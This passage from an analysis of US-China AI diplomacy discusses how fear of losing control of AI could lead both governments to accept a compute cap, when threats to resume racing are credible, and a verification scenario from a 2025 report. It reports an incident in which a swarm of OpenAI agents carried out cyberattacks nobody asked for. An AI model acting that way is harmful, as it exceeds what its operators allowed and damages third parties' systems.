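Fear of losing control of AI could give both governments a reason to stop, whichever is ahead. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Triolo says Chinese safety researchers are also very concerned about loss of control. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, described AI as a direct threat to the Communist Party's control and called for more government oversight of it. Singer thinks Beijing's rejection of a slowdown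 probably reflects its relations with Washington and could change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The two governments could at least compare such evidence in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" they agreed to in September, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

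This fear makes a cap more likely and the compute gap less important, but it can also make an agreement harder to enforce. When Gan assumes a much higher risk, an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after it catches the follower cheating. Its threat to resume the race is then not believable, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

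China might even want a cap most when it is furthest behind in compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and an AI system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that American developers will use the system to build something far more powerful, and threatens war unless they slow down. The United States agrees to limits, which inspectors check mostly on American soil, to avoid a possible nuclear conflict. China demands the cap because it is behind, and its nuclear arsenal is a large part of why the United States would have to take the demand seriously.
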